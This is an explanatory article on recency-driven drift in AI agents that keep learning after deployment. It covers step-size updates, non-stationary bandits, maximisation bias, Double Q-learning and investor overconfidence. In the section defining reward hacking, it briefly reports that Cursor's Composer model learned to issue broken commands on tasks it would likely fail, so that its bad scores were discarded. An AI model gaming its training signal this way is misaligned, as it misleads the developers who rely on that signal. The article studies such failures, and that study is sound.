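# Recency-driven drift in AI agents that keep learning from their own deployment

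## What is recency-driven drift, and how does an agent learn in deployment?

Recency-driven drift is a lasting change in an AI agent's estimates, confidence or behaviour that results from giving recent results more weight than they deserve. It can occur in agents that keep learning after release. Most agents do not, because their developers train them, freeze them and then deploy them, a practice that Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call "train-then-fix". Some agents, though, retrain on their users' reactions, or write down lessons from finished tasks and read them back later. After a run of good results, such an agent may overrate the method it happened to use, state more confidence than its record warrants, and move away from the behaviour its developer tested before release. The last step would be a change in its values and goals, meaning what it is disposed to pursue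 or respect across situations. Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time, so it matters which step a given result covers.

### A coding agent and its parts

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions, sees their results and acts again. For example, a coding agent might repair software, and its developer might score it on whether users keep its edits. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does something similar with its Composer model, tracking whether the model's edits survive in users' code and shipping a retrained version as often as every five hours.

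The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, usually a set of probabilities. For example, on a typical bug report it might patch the faulty line with probability 0.8 and rewrite the whole function with probability 0.2. The reward is the score it then receives, here 1 if the user keeps the edit and 0 if the user undoes it. A value estimate (unrelated to moral values) is the agent's estimate of how much reward an action or situation will bring, so a value estimate of 0.6 for rewriting means the agent expects users to keep six in ten rewrites. Some agents compute these numbers explicitly. In an agent that runs on a language model, the estimate is often only implicit in how readily the model rewrites functions, or in a saved note that rewriting works well.

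Confidence is the probability an agent assigns, in words or through its choices, to being right or succeeding. Calibration is how closely that probability matches the actual rate of success. If the coding agent reports 90% confidence in its edits but users keep only 60% of them, it is poorly calibrated, even if the edits are useful.

Agents can be badly calibrated before any drift sets in. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 hard programming tasks to three leading models of the time, then had the same models inspect the finished patches and estimate the chance that each was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, against a true rate of 35%. Gemini 3 Pro's was 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 61% against 27%. The models did not learn from one task to the next, so the experiment does not test for drift,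 which would require showing that the gap widens as an agent learns.

Early evidence on that point is mixed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey reporting that stated confidence becomes more inflated as an agent's context memory expands. *EvoGroup* (2026) tested agents that revise their own prompts and procedures and found the opposite. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of runs that were confident and correct rose by 15.83% after the revisions, and the share that were confident but wrong fell by 6.25%.

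A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, the numbers inside its neural network that training adjusts. A developer can go back to a checkpoint, or use it as an anchor: an earlier checkpoint or policy to which later updates must stay close. Closeness needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one policy's probabilities lie from another's. For a new policy P and an old policy Q,

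KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

The divergence is the sum, over all actions, of the logarithm of the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, weighted by how often the new policy takes that action. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the coding agent's probabilities of patching and rewriting go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.22; if they go to 0.1 and 0.9, it is 1.15. The order of the policies matters, since reversing old and new in the first example gives 0.19. Because the formula uses only probabilities, a shift between two harmless habits gives the same divergence as an equally large shift from a safe habit to a dangerous one.

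### Places for a lasting update

Continual learning means making lasting updates to an agent during deployment, and retraining is only one way to do this. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides the parts that can be updated into the model, the context (which in the survey includes instructions and long-term memory), the tools and the architecture. A slightly finer division is useful here because changes to these parts differ in how long they last and how easily a person can inspect them.

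| Place | What changes | In the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the neural network | Training on kept and undone edits makes rewrites more likely for every user |
| Context | The text the model reads while it works | Earlier edits and the user's replies, for as long as the session keeps them |
| Memory bank | A store of past episodes or lessons that the agent writes and later reads | A note that rewriting the function solved a similar bug |
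| Instructions and scaffold | The standing prompt, and the program that calls the model | A new rule to rewrite by default, or a dropped checking step |
| Tools | Programs that the agent can run | A script, written by the agent, that automates rewrites |

Retraining a large model after every session costs too much, which is why many designs leave the weights alone and change everything around them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, call these surroundings the harness and write the update as

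cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, Hₜ)

where cₜ is the harness after t tasks, Hₜ is the record of all tasks, attempts and rewards so far, and f is the procedure that turns the two into the next harness. They tested three such procedures on streams of tasks whose subject or rules shifted along the way. ReasoningBank distils episodes into a memory bank and retrieves the most similar item; GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the prompt; Meta-Harness edits prompt, memory, skills and control code together. By the end of the streams the average gains over the starting harness were 2.5, 3.7 and 1.4 percentage points. Learning in deployment helped, then, though modestly.

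The problem arises in f, which usually uses only part of the record, as Chen and colleagues note. If that part is the newest, older results have no effect on the output, however many there are. This is an extreme form of recency weighting, which means counting newer results more than older ones when forming an estimate.

### One turn of the loop

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes the common cycle of such agents, which run an episode, observe the feedback, update something that persists, and use it in later episodes. For example, the coding agent might receive a bug report and rewrite the function. The user keeps the edit, so the reward is 1. An update, perhaps a training step or a line in the memory bank, then raises the probability that the agent rewrites the function on the next bug reports from 0.2 to 0.5.

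The agent's evidence has also changed, with rewrites now supplying half of its results instead of a fifth. If the probability of a rewrite climbs to 0.9, only one result in ten will concern one-line patches, and the agent will have little evidence to correct an estimate of patching that is too low. In supervised training a person fixes the data in advance, but here the policy partly determines the data, which then determine the next policy. Fresh on-policy data, meaning data produced by the version of the agent being trained, do not remove this difficulty because they include few results from actions that version has stopped taking.

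An agent's actions can also change the world it learns from. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that keeps suggesting certain content until its users' tastes change. They also describe the ride-hailing company Lyft, where sending a driver to one passenger moves the driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft let its matching system learn from outcomes as they came in, which added more than $30 million a year in revenue. This kind of learning goes wrong when the update step infers more from a result than the result supports. Designers can choose how much evidence an update requires. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* compares memory that extracts a rule from a single episode with memory that activates a rule only after several episodes have corroborated it.

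### What counts as drift

Whether recent results get "more weight than they deserve" depends on whether the work has changed. Suppose users kept 60 of the coding agent's first 100 rewrites and then kept the next five. Counting all 105 equally gives an estimate that users keep 62% of rewrites. If users also kept three of the five before the lucky run, counting only the latest ten gives 80%. Ten results are too few to show whether the work has changed. If it hasn't, 80% is too high, and an agent that rewrites more because of it has drifted. But if the users have just moved to a project where rewriting suits the code, 80% may be closer to the truth than 62%.

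Before attributing a change in an agent's behavior to drift, we need to rule out a change in its environment. Researchers call an environment non-stationary when its rewards or rules change over time. Behdin and colleagues argue that most real deployments are non-stationary, because seasons change, hardware wears out, regulations change, and the people in charge revise what they want. An agent that adapts to such changes is working as intended, so a large difference between its current policy and the released one is not enough to show drift.

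Forgetting is the loss of an older skill when new learning overwrites it. In one stream tested by Chen and colleagues, GEPA gained 15.5 points on tasks that required asking the user for missing details, then lost 13 of those points while adapting to tasks that penalised needless questions. An agent can forget in this way without overrating anything.

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what was wanted. The error is in the reward, whereas in recency-driven drift the reward may be sound and the error is in the agent's estimate of it. Cursor's training, for example, at first discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the bad score. Its implicit estimate was correct, since broken commands did protect the score, but the reward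 was flawed. Both problems can occur in one system, and from outside both look like an agent doing more of what has recently been rewarded.

### Investors after a good run

Share traders offer a parallel. *Learning to be Overconfident* (Gervais and Odean, 2001) presents a mathematical model of a market in which traders do not know their own ability and infer it from their successes and failures. They take too much credit for their successes, so their overconfidence grows early in their careers. With more experience, they come to judge themselves more accurately.

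A calculation much simpler than that model shows how an excess can grow and then shrink. Suppose skilled traders are right 60% of the time and unskilled ones 50%. An unskilled newcomer starts out thinking they are equally likely to be either, and is then right exactly half the time. Someone who correctly applied Bayes' rule for revising probabilities would put the newcomer's chance of being skilled at 45% after 10 trades, 11% after 100 and practically zero after 1,000. A newcomer who counts each success as 1.2 successes would instead arrive at 49%, 45% and 10%, an excess of about 5 points, then 33, then 10. If the newcomer counts each success as 1.5, they grow ever more certain that they are skilled.

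*Online Investors* (Barber and Odean, 2002) studied the trading accounts of 1,607 people who switched from telephone to online trading in the 1990s. Before the switch, these investors beat the market by more than 2% a year. Afterwards, they traded more actively and more speculatively, and lagged the market by more than 3% a year. Trading costs accounted for much of the shortfall. Before costs, they trailed by only 1.2%, according to The Motley Fool's *Is Online Trading Dangerous to Your Wealth?*. Barber and Odean argue that lower costs and faster execution do not explain the change in behaviour, but that overconfidence can, when reinforced by self-attribution (crediting success to oneself) and illusions of knowledge and control.

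Some details of the study complicate this lesson. *Does Online Trading Change Investor Behavior?* (2002), a companion version, matched households that switched to online trading with households that had earned similar returns over the previous 12 months. The main results barely changed, so good recent returns alone cannot explain the heavier trading and the losses. The earlier gains had also come mainly from shares that the investors already held when the records began, rather than from their trades in that period, so they reflected little trading skill. Turnover rose on average, but the median household's hardly rose, while a tenth of households raised theirs by 109% or more. *The Internet and the Investor* (Barber and Odean, 2001) raises the possibility that faster feedback draws attention to recent performance, but acknowledges that its evidence cannot prove that going online causes people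 to trade more.

The likeness between investors and AI agents is only in their behaviour. Human overconfidence comes from human psychology, whereas a coding agent changes through a training algorithm or a text file. The investor studies can therefore suggest what to look for in agents, but they don't prove anything about them.

### Three effects that can occur apart

The story of the overconfident investor runs together three effects, and an agent may show any one of them without the others.

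An agent may give recent results more weight than old ones. This alone doesn't bias it towards good news. After five rewrites in a row are undone, the coding agent that counts only its latest ten results would underrate rewriting as badly as it overrated it before. Its estimates fluctuate more, but they are too high only some of the time.

An agent may give more weight to successes than to failures, as the traders in Gervais and Odean's model do. This pushes its estimates upwards even when old and new results count equally. The coding agent would have this bias if its memory bank kept only the notes on edits that users accepted.

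An agent may also choose the option with the best record and trust that record too much, an error called maximisation bias. Suppose the coding agent has ten methods, users keep 60% of the edits from each in the long run, and the agent has tried each one 20 times. By luck alone, the best of the ten records will be about 76% on average. The agent then overrates its favourite by about 16 points, even though it has weighed every result fairly.

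The effects can do more harm together than alone. When the trader counts each success as 1.2 successes, the estimate still falls to 10% after 1,000 trades because the long record eventually outweighs the bias. If the same trader remembers only the latest 100 trades, the estimate stays at 45% as long as the record stays even.

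## Why would an agent give recent results more weight?

Giving recent results more weight helps an agent keep up when its work changes, but its estimates then rest on fewer results, so luck affects them more. The right weighting depends on how fast the work changes, which is usually unknown to the agent.

### Two ways to keep a running estimate

The simplest value estimate is the plain average of all results so far. An agent can compute it without storing every result. If Q is the average of the first n − 1 results and R is the nth result, the new average is

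Q ← Q + (1/n)(R − Q)

The surprise, R − Q, is how far the new result lies from the estimate, and the agent adds 1/n of it to the estimate. The 100th result moves the estimate by a hundredth of the surprise and the 1,000th by a thousandth, so all results end up with equal weight.

The constant-step update replaces 1/n with a fixed fraction α, the step size:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

The right-hand side equals αR + (1 − α)Q, so each update multiplies everything already in the estimate by 1 − α. A result enters with weight α, and k updates later its weight is α(1 − α)^k. With α = 0.2, the newest result has a weight of 0.2, and the two before it have weights of 0.16 and 0.128. The latest ten results together have 89% of the weight, however many came before them.

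Suppose users keep 60% of the coding agent's rewrites in the long run, and its estimate stands at 0.6 after 100 trials. Users then happen to keep five rewrites in a row. A constant-step estimate with α = 0.2 rises to 0.87, while the plain average rises only to 0.62. The long-run rate is still 60%, so the constant-step estimate is 27 points too high.

Suppose the true rate instead falls from 0.6 to 0.3, perhaps because the users have moved to code that needs only small repairs. After ten trials with typical results, the constant-step estimate is about 0.33 and the plain average is about 0.57, which is 27 points too high. An agent can therefore overrate a method because of old successes as well as recent ones.

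### Noise in a stable world

Like other forms of recency weighting, the constant-step update applies the same rule to successes and failures. Five failures in a row would lower the estimate from 0.6 to 0.20, a larger change than five successes would cause. Five straight failures are also rarer. At a 60% success rate, five given trials all succeed 8% of the time and all fail 1% of the time. Over all possible runs, the average estimate stays at 0.6. A wrong starting estimate biases later ones, but with α = 0.2 its weight falls to about 1% after 20 updates.

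What recency weighting adds is spread. Let V be the variance of the estimate and σ² the variance of a single result. Each update mixes a share 1 − α of the old estimate with a share α of an independent new result, so the new variance is (1 − α)²V + α²σ². In the long run the variance stops changing, which gives

V = σ² · α/(2 − α)

The typical error is the square root of V. For a success rate of 0.6, σ² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so with α = 0.2 the estimate is typically off by about 0.16, however long the agent works. The plain average's typical error is 0.05 after 100 trials and 0.015 after 1,000. If the true success rate stays constant, recency weighting makes the estimate noisier but doesn't by itself inflate it, though the noise can lead to inflation through maximisation bias.

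A smaller step reduces the noise but slows the response to a real change:

| Step size α | Typical error in a stable world | As noisy as a plain average of | Trials to close half the gap after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 3 results | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 9 results | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 39 results | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 199 results | 69 |

The plain average responds more slowly to change the longer it has run. If the true value shifts after 100 trials, the average takes another 100 to move halfway to the new value, and if the shift comes after 1,000 trials, it takes another 1,000.

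The best step size depends on how much the true success rate changes relative to the noise. If the rate wanders at random and changes little per trial, the step size with the smallest average squared error is roughly the typical change per trial divided by σ. Here σ is 0.49, so a rate that wanders by one percentage point per trial calls for a step of about 0.02. A step of 0.2 would be right only if the rate moved by about 11 points per trial, so the agent in the example learns much too fast for most environments.

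### Choosing among options whose payoffs change

The agent's choices also determine which results it sees. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, in which the agent learns only the payoff of the option it picks. The coding agent's choice between patching and rewriting is a bandit problem with two options.

An agent that always picks the highest estimate can get stuck. In a standard test on 2,000 random problems with ten options each, such an agent found the best option in only about a third of them. In the rest, its first tries of the best option disappointed and it never went back. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms avoid this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In each round t, the agent picks the option a with the largest value of

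Q(a) + c · √( ln t / N(a) )

where N(a) is the number of times it has tried that option and c sets the size of the bonus. An option with few trials gets a large bonus, so the agent returns to it now and then.

When payoffs change, N(a) overstates what the agent knows, because it includes trials from before the change. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2011) analyses two remedies for cases where payoffs stay constant for a while and then jump at unknown times. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past trial by a factor γ, slightly below 1, in each round. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last τ rounds.

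Discounted UCB resembles the constant-step update with γ = 1 − α, except in how it treats options the agent has abandoned. The constant-step update changes an estimate only when the agent tries that option, so a coding agent that gives up one-line patches keeps its old estimate of them indefinitely. Under discounting, the evidence about patches loses weight every round, and their exploration bonus grows until the agent tries one again. With γ = 0.99, 50 trials' worth of evidence counts for fewer than 7 trials after 200 rounds without a patch.

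*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies discounted UCB to the further training of language models, where payoffs change because training changes the model itself. Here too, old trials "gradually expire", so the algorithm must keep exploring. The paper proves a limit on how far an option's discounted average can lag behind its true payoff. The limit is larger when the average has a longer memory or the option has few recent trials.

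### The price of not knowing how fast things change

Researchers score bandit algorithms by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with a benchmark. When conditions are stable, the benchmark is the best single option. *NCCL-BOT* (2026), which uses bandits to tune communication between graphics processors, calls that comparison "meaningless" once the best option can change. Network congestion or another job on the same machines can make a poor setting the best one mid-run. The usual alternative is dynamic regret, which compares the agent with whichever option is best at each moment.

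A rough calculation shows how the best window depends on the rate of change. Take T rounds with L abrupt changes. After each change, the window contains misleading results for about τ rounds, which costs about L × τ in all. A short window has its own cost, because the agent must retest the weaker options about ln T times per window, or (T/τ) × ln T times in all. The sum of the two is smallest at

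τ = √( T · ln T / L )

With 10,000 rounds, the best window is about 150 rounds if there are 4 changes and about 75 if there are 16. Real payoffs would alter these numbers, but four times as many changes would still halve the best window.

With that window, regret grows as √(LT), apart from logarithmic factors. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the same rate for sliding windows and for methods that detect changes, and a rate of D^(1/3) · T^(2/3) when payoffs may drift gradually by a total of D. Garivier and Moulines proved that both of their algorithms come within a logarithmic factor of the lowest regret possible under abrupt changes. If changes keep coming at a steady rate, L grows in proportion to T and so does the regret, so even a well-tuned agent keeps adding regret with each change.

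These guarantees assume that the designer has matched the window or discount to the rate of change. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that this assumption matters even when the world changes at most once, because no window length then gives sliding-window UCB the best achievable growth in regret. A window short enough to drop misleading results soon after a change also discards useful results if no change comes. In algorithms that keep their full history, by contrast, the large stock of old evidence outweighs the new.

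Experiments have not settled which method of forgetting is better. Chen (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*, simulated abrupt and gradual changes using data on film ratings and online recommendations. A well-configured sliding window performed well, but discounted UCB had linear regret, meaning it kept losing reward at a steady rate. The theoretical guarantee applies to a discount that suits the rate of change, so this one small simulation need not contradict it. Sliding windows have also worked inside larger systems. *Agent57* (2020), an agent that beat a human benchmark on 57 Atari games, used a simplified version to choose among its policies during training.

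These findings all concern the first step in recency-driven drift, in which recent results affect an agent's value estimates and choices. Bandit algorithms have no stated confidence to measure, and their goal, the reward, comes from outside.

### The argument for never-ending learning

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Their argument covers what they call measurable deployment, where the agent has too little capacity or computing time to find an ideal policy but still receives a trustworthy reward signal. No policy it can find is best in every situation, but the agent can use the reward to find where its current policy falls short. An agent that stops learning wastes that information. They grant that some agents can safely stop, such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game.

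The paper lists four sources of change after release: the agent's own effects on its surroundings, outside changes such as wear, revised goals, and situations that were absent from the agent's training.

Recency weighting suits some of these changes better than others. After a change of goal, old rewards measure the wrong thing, and the agent should stop relying on them quickly. Rare disasters, which Behdin and colleagues count among the new situations, require a long memory. With α = 0.2, a disaster has a weight of about three in a million after 50 uneventful tasks, whereas a plain average of 1,000 results would give it a weight of one in a thousand. Just after a disaster, the constant-step estimate is far too low. For most of the time between disasters it is slightly too high, so the agent usually underrates the danger even though the errors balance on average.

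Experiments support continued learning, though in simple settings. David Abel and colleagues found that a learner with a fixed step size consistently beat one whose learning tapered off, in an environment that switched between different rules. Earlier work by Richard Sutton and colleagues found that continued learning helped even in a stable environment, if the agent could not observe everything relevant. A coding agent might face this situation when a user alternates between two kinds of code that look alike to it. The mix never changes, but the agent can tell from the latest results which kind the user is working on.

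Behdin and colleagues also ran their own test, in which an agent had to swing a pendulum upright while simulated rust stiffened its joint. One agent kept learning with a step size of 0.1 and stayed close to its best performance. Copies of it, frozen every 30,000 steps, got worse as the rust built up because they had never learned to push hard enough. On a pendulum without rust, the later frozen copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. The test shows that continuing to learn helps when change is steady, but it did not compare different step sizes.

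One objection is that a developer can test a frozen policy thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy either degrades or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. This shows that freezing a policy has risks, but not that an agent that updates itself is safer. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the agent misbehaves. They also accept that a failing sensor could corrupt what the agent learns from it, which is why their argument requires a reward signal that people can trust.

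An agent that never stops learning can also learn very slowly. Its step size must never shrink to zero, but a step of 0.01 meets that condition as well as a step of 0.2. Behdin and colleagues suggest introducing artificial changes during development to find out how aggressively a system should adapt. Another approach is to let the agent adjust its own step size, although they cite work in which two widely used optimisers, RMSProp and Adam, proved unsuitable for this even in a simple continual-learning task.

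### Slower learning under drift

In some recent tests, adjusting slowly worked at least as well as adjusting quickly, even when conditions changed. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, combined the predictions of five classifiers and adjusted each one's weight as outcomes came in, using a learning rate that set how strongly each outcome moved the weights. Wang compared a theoretically recommended rate with half and double that rate when the classifiers' quality flipped halfway through, shifted gradually, or oscillated. The slowest rate had the lowest regret, or tied for it, in every case. With a sudden flip and T = 1,000 rounds, regret divided by √T was 0.022 at half the recommended rate, 0.062 at the recommended rate and 0.159 at double.

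Wang measured regret against the best fixed weighting in hindsight. This makes slow learners look better than they are, because a learner that barely changes its weighting can stay close to a fixed one. If every learner faced the same outcomes, the benchmark does not affect their ranking, because each is compared with the same total reward. But this benchmark doesn't show how much reward they all lost compared with a weighting that followed the drift.

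The range of speeds was also narrow, with the fastest only four times the slowest. In a separate test over 1,000 rounds, Wang tried a wider range and found that both extremes did badly. Regret was 9.73 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 10.83 at a rate of 1, but −0.58 at 0.1, so the learner with the middle rate beat every fixed weighting.

Giving recent results more weight did better on another measure in the same paper, the share of positive cases that the combined classifiers missed. Wang compared fixed weights with weights recomputed over a sliding window of 50 results. The window cut the share missed from 15.2% to 11.9% after a sudden change, and from 16.0% to 12.7% under recurring changes. Under gradual change it made almost no difference, with 6.1% missed against 5.9% for the fixed weights. An important difference from a deployed agent is that all five classifiers made a prediction in every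 round, so any improvement in a classifier with little weight could still be detected. An agent that has stopped using a method gets no new results from it.

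## When do recent successes inflate a value estimate?

By itself, weighting recent results more heavily only makes a value estimate noisier. Inflation requires lucky errors to be treated differently from unlucky ones. This happens if the agent picks the option with the highest estimate and treats that estimate as accurate, or if it learns more from wins than from losses. An agent's choices can also push estimates down, because an agent that drops a method after a bad start gets no more results to correct its low estimate.

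### Picking the best-looking option

Suppose a coding agent has several methods, and users keep 60% of the edits each one produces. The agent tries every method in each round and uses a step size of 0.2, so its estimate of each method's success rate is typically off by about 0.16. The highest estimate averages about 0.69 with two methods and about 0.85 with ten. The excess over the true rate of 0.6 is maximisation bias, which arises because the method with the highest estimate has usually had good luck.

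These figures use a normal approximation, in which the higher of two independent estimates lies on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of ten lies 1.54 above it. The excess is therefore proportional to the noise. An agent that keeps plain averages gradually gets rid of both. With ten methods, its best-looking estimate averages 0.68 after 100 trials of each method and 0.62 after 1,000. With a constant step the noise never dies away, so the excess remains however long the agent works:

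| Step size α | True rate | Best-looking of two | Best-looking of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Recency weighting combined with maximisation bias is the most direct route from recent successes to an inflated estimate.

Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They studied people who rank alternatives by estimated value, choose the top one and are then disappointed. In one of their examples with three alternatives, each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. If the three are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

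The shortfall shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. For true values spaced 1 apart, the paper gave a shortfall of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, corrected a simulation error and raised this figure to 0.54. At that spacing the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time, so a choice can be right even when its estimated value is much too high. At a spacing of 3, the choice is right 98% of the time and the shortfall is only 0.07. For a coding agent with a step size of 0.2, a spacing of 1 would correspond to three methods with true rates 16 points apart, and the agent would overrate its pick by about 9 points.

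The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is a Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". It pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisy. In a simple version,

adjusted estimate = m + (Q − m) · τ²/(τ² + V)

where m is the average true rate across methods, τ is the typical spread of the true rates around m, and V is the variance of the estimate Q. If true rates typically differ from 0.6 by 0.1, an estimate of 0.85 with a typical error of 0.16 shrinks to 0.67. The difficulty lies in finding τ. If the designer sets it too high, much of the excess remains, and if it is too low, the agent ignores real differences between methods.

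### Estimates that feed on estimates

Many tasks take several steps and bring a reward only at the end. A coding agent might first decide whether to run the tests or read the code, and only then decide how to edit. To value the first decision, it needs to know how good a position that decision leads to. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, answers this with the highest estimate in the next situation. When action a in situation s brings a reward r and leads to situation s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target

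r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the agent learns one estimate from another.

The maximum brings maximisation bias into the target. The update then adds the excess to Q(s, a), and from there it can spread to the estimates for whatever came before s. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of the effect. Suppose n actions are equally good, and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. A single target is then too high by an average of

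γ · ε · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the excess is 0.06. But if every step in a long chain adds 0.06 and passes back 90% of the excess it receives from later steps, the total approaches 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6.

Thrun and Schwartz calculated how accurate the estimates would have to be for Q-learning to find a path of 60 steps, with five actions at each step and a reward of 1 at the end. Under pessimistic assumptions, the error ε had to stay below 0.01. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With one kind of neural network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no outcome could give a reward above 1.

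Random rewards can also inflate value estimates without a neural network. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), Hado van Hasselt had agents learn the value of 170 one-dollar roulette bets and of walking away. Nearly all the bets lose 5.3 cents on average. The agents updated every action in each round, and after 100,000 rounds Q-learning's estimate for every bet was more than $22.

The step size in that run was 1/n, the same as for a plain average, so severe inflation does not require recency weighting. Van Hasselt also tried a step size of 1/n^0.8, which gives newer results more weight, and the estimated value of the bets was lower, at about $9.60. This is probably because the earliest targets, which rest on very few results, are the most inflated, and a plain average keeps counting them in full. When an agent bootstraps, recency weighting can therefore reduce inflation by giving old errors less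 weight.

### Choosing with one record and scoring with another

Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two sets of estimates, A and B, and to toss a coin after each result to decide which set learns from it. If A is to learn, the update has three steps:

1. Find the next action that has the highest estimate in A.
2. Look up the estimate for that same action in B.
3. Move A's estimate towards the reward plus γ times B's figure.

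When B is updated, the two sets swap roles. Lucky results can put an action at the top of A's ranking, but they don't inflate B's estimate because B wasn't updated on them. On the roulette problem, Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster than Q-learning. A coding agent could apply the same idea by choosing its favourite method based on odd-numbered tasks and scoring it on even-numbered ones.

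This procedure can produce estimates that are too low. Suppose one method succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%, and A ranks the worse one first in a fifth of cases. B's estimate for A's choice will then average 66%, which is the true average success rate of A's choices but lower than the better method's 70%.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver tested the idea on a larger scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). They found that the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, overestimated its future rewards in all 49 games they tried. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. Their alternative, Double DQN, chooses the next action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy that DQN already kept. With Double DQN, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%,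 on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%.

Overestimation harms behaviour when it is larger for some actions than for others. If every action were overestimated by the same amount, their ranking would not change. DQN played Pong perfectly even though its value estimates were slightly too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved that errors from any source, including a changing environment, can raise the maximum estimate.

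Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games, because it evaluates actions with an older copy of the network, which shares many of the current network's errors. When they trained two estimators on different samples of the agent's experience, overestimation fell in 42 games and performance improved in 47. The summary score across games was 31% higher than Double DQN's. Giving each estimator its own network lowered the estimates further, often to below the true values. The score was then only 23% higher, so the most accurate estimator does not always perform best.

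TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, two widely used algorithms for continuous actions such as steering, try to limit overestimation by training two value estimators and using the lower estimate. Averaged-DQN instead averages the estimates from several past copies of the network.

All these experiments concern value estimates and game scores under a fixed reward. Few language-model agents calculate such a maximum explicitly, but an agent that tries ten prompts, saves the best one and records its score as the expected performance makes the same mistake. Running that prompt on new tasks would reveal the error.

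### When wins count for more than losses

An agent may also overrate a method that it never compared with anything else. The constant-step update uses the same α after a success as after a failure. Suppose instead that a success moves the estimate by a fraction α⁺ of the surprise and a failure by a fraction α⁻. If the true success rate is p, a success comes with probability p and raises the estimate Q by α⁺(1 − Q). A failure comes with probability 1 − p and lowers it by α⁻Q. The average movement is zero when these two effects balance, at

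Q = pα⁺ / (pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻)

With p = 0.6, α⁺ = 0.2 and α⁻ = 0.1, the estimate settles around 0.75. If we swap the two step sizes, it settles around 0.43.

The value the estimate settles at depends only on the ratio of the steps. Steps of 0.02 and 0.01 also lead to 0.75, with less fluctuation on the way. So neither slower learning nor more data removes this excess, although slower learning does shrink the excess that comes from picking the best-looking option.

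The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. A 60% success rate means odds of 1.5 to 1. An agent that learns twice as fast from successes as from failures doubles those odds in its estimate to 3 to 1, or 75%. If every result is either a success or a failure, the estimated odds double for every method, so the agent still ranks its methods correctly on average. But it would make worse decisions about whether a method is good enough to use without review.

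With partial credit, the agent can also rank methods in the wrong order. For example, one method might always earn 0.6, while another earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The estimate for the steady method settles at 0.6, where every reward matches it. The estimate for the erratic method settles around 0.67, so the agent comes to favour it even though it earns only 0.5 on average.

People seem to learn in this lopsided way. In *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017) gave volunteers a simple task of learning from the outcomes of their choices. The volunteers adjusted more after outcomes that were better than expected than after worse ones. The experiment showed optimism in basic trial-and-error learning, though researchers had often attributed it to how people handle beliefs about their future lives. A later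 review, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, reports that studies across settings and species generally find the same asymmetry, and argues that it makes expectations too optimistic.

None of this implies that AI agents learn more from successes than from failures. The standard update treats both the same way, and an agent would need a technical reason to do otherwise, such as a training procedure that discards most failed episodes. Whether language models react more strongly to good news than to bad news in their context is a separate empirical question.

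### Methods that the agent stops trying

An agent that acts on its estimates can also make them too low. Suppose an agent tries a method that works half the time, and tries it a second time only if the first attempt succeeds. Half of these agents fail on the first attempt and record a success rate of 0. A quarter succeed twice and record 1, and the remaining quarter succeed once, then fail, and record 0.5. The average recorded rate is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375, which is below the true rate of 0.5.

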